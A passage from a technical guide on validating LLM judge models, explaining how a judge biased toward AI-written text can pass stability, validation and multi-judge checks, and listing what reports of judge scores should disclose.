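- Validation: compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance.
- Several judges: have separate evaluators score one criterion each, and run at least two different models on the same output.

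This is good general advice, but a judge could pass all three checks and still be biased towards AI text. A judge that adds 0.6 points to every AI text on every run is stable. Its validation results on a mixed sample can look excellent, as in the eight-text example, and a second model with the same bias will agree with it. Validating separately on human and AI texts would catch most of this.

Comparing a judge's agreement with people on AI-written and human-written text takes more ratings than developers may expect. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Google tutorial, recommends checking a judge against 30 to 50 human-rated examples. A set of 40, split equally, has 20 AI-written texts and 20 human-written ones. If the judge agrees with people on 16 of the 20 AI-written texts, its true agreement rate on such texts could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A sample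 this size can expose a judge that is badly wrong, but it can't show that a judge works equally well on both kinds of text.

### What a report of judge scores should state

- The judge's exact version, prompt, rubric and scale, and what it was told about the authors.
- How many texts people wrote, how many came from each model and how many were AI-edited, or that this is unknown.
- Who provided the human ratings, how they chose the texts, and how well the raters agreed with each other.
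- The judge's agreement with those ratings, corrected for chance, for human texts and for each model's texts.
- The share of each group's texts that got the highest possible score.
- Average scores before and after correction, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the human-rated sample.
- For a panel, each member's average error on human and AI texts as well as the panel's.
- Whether the evidence supports decisions about single texts or only comparisons of averages.
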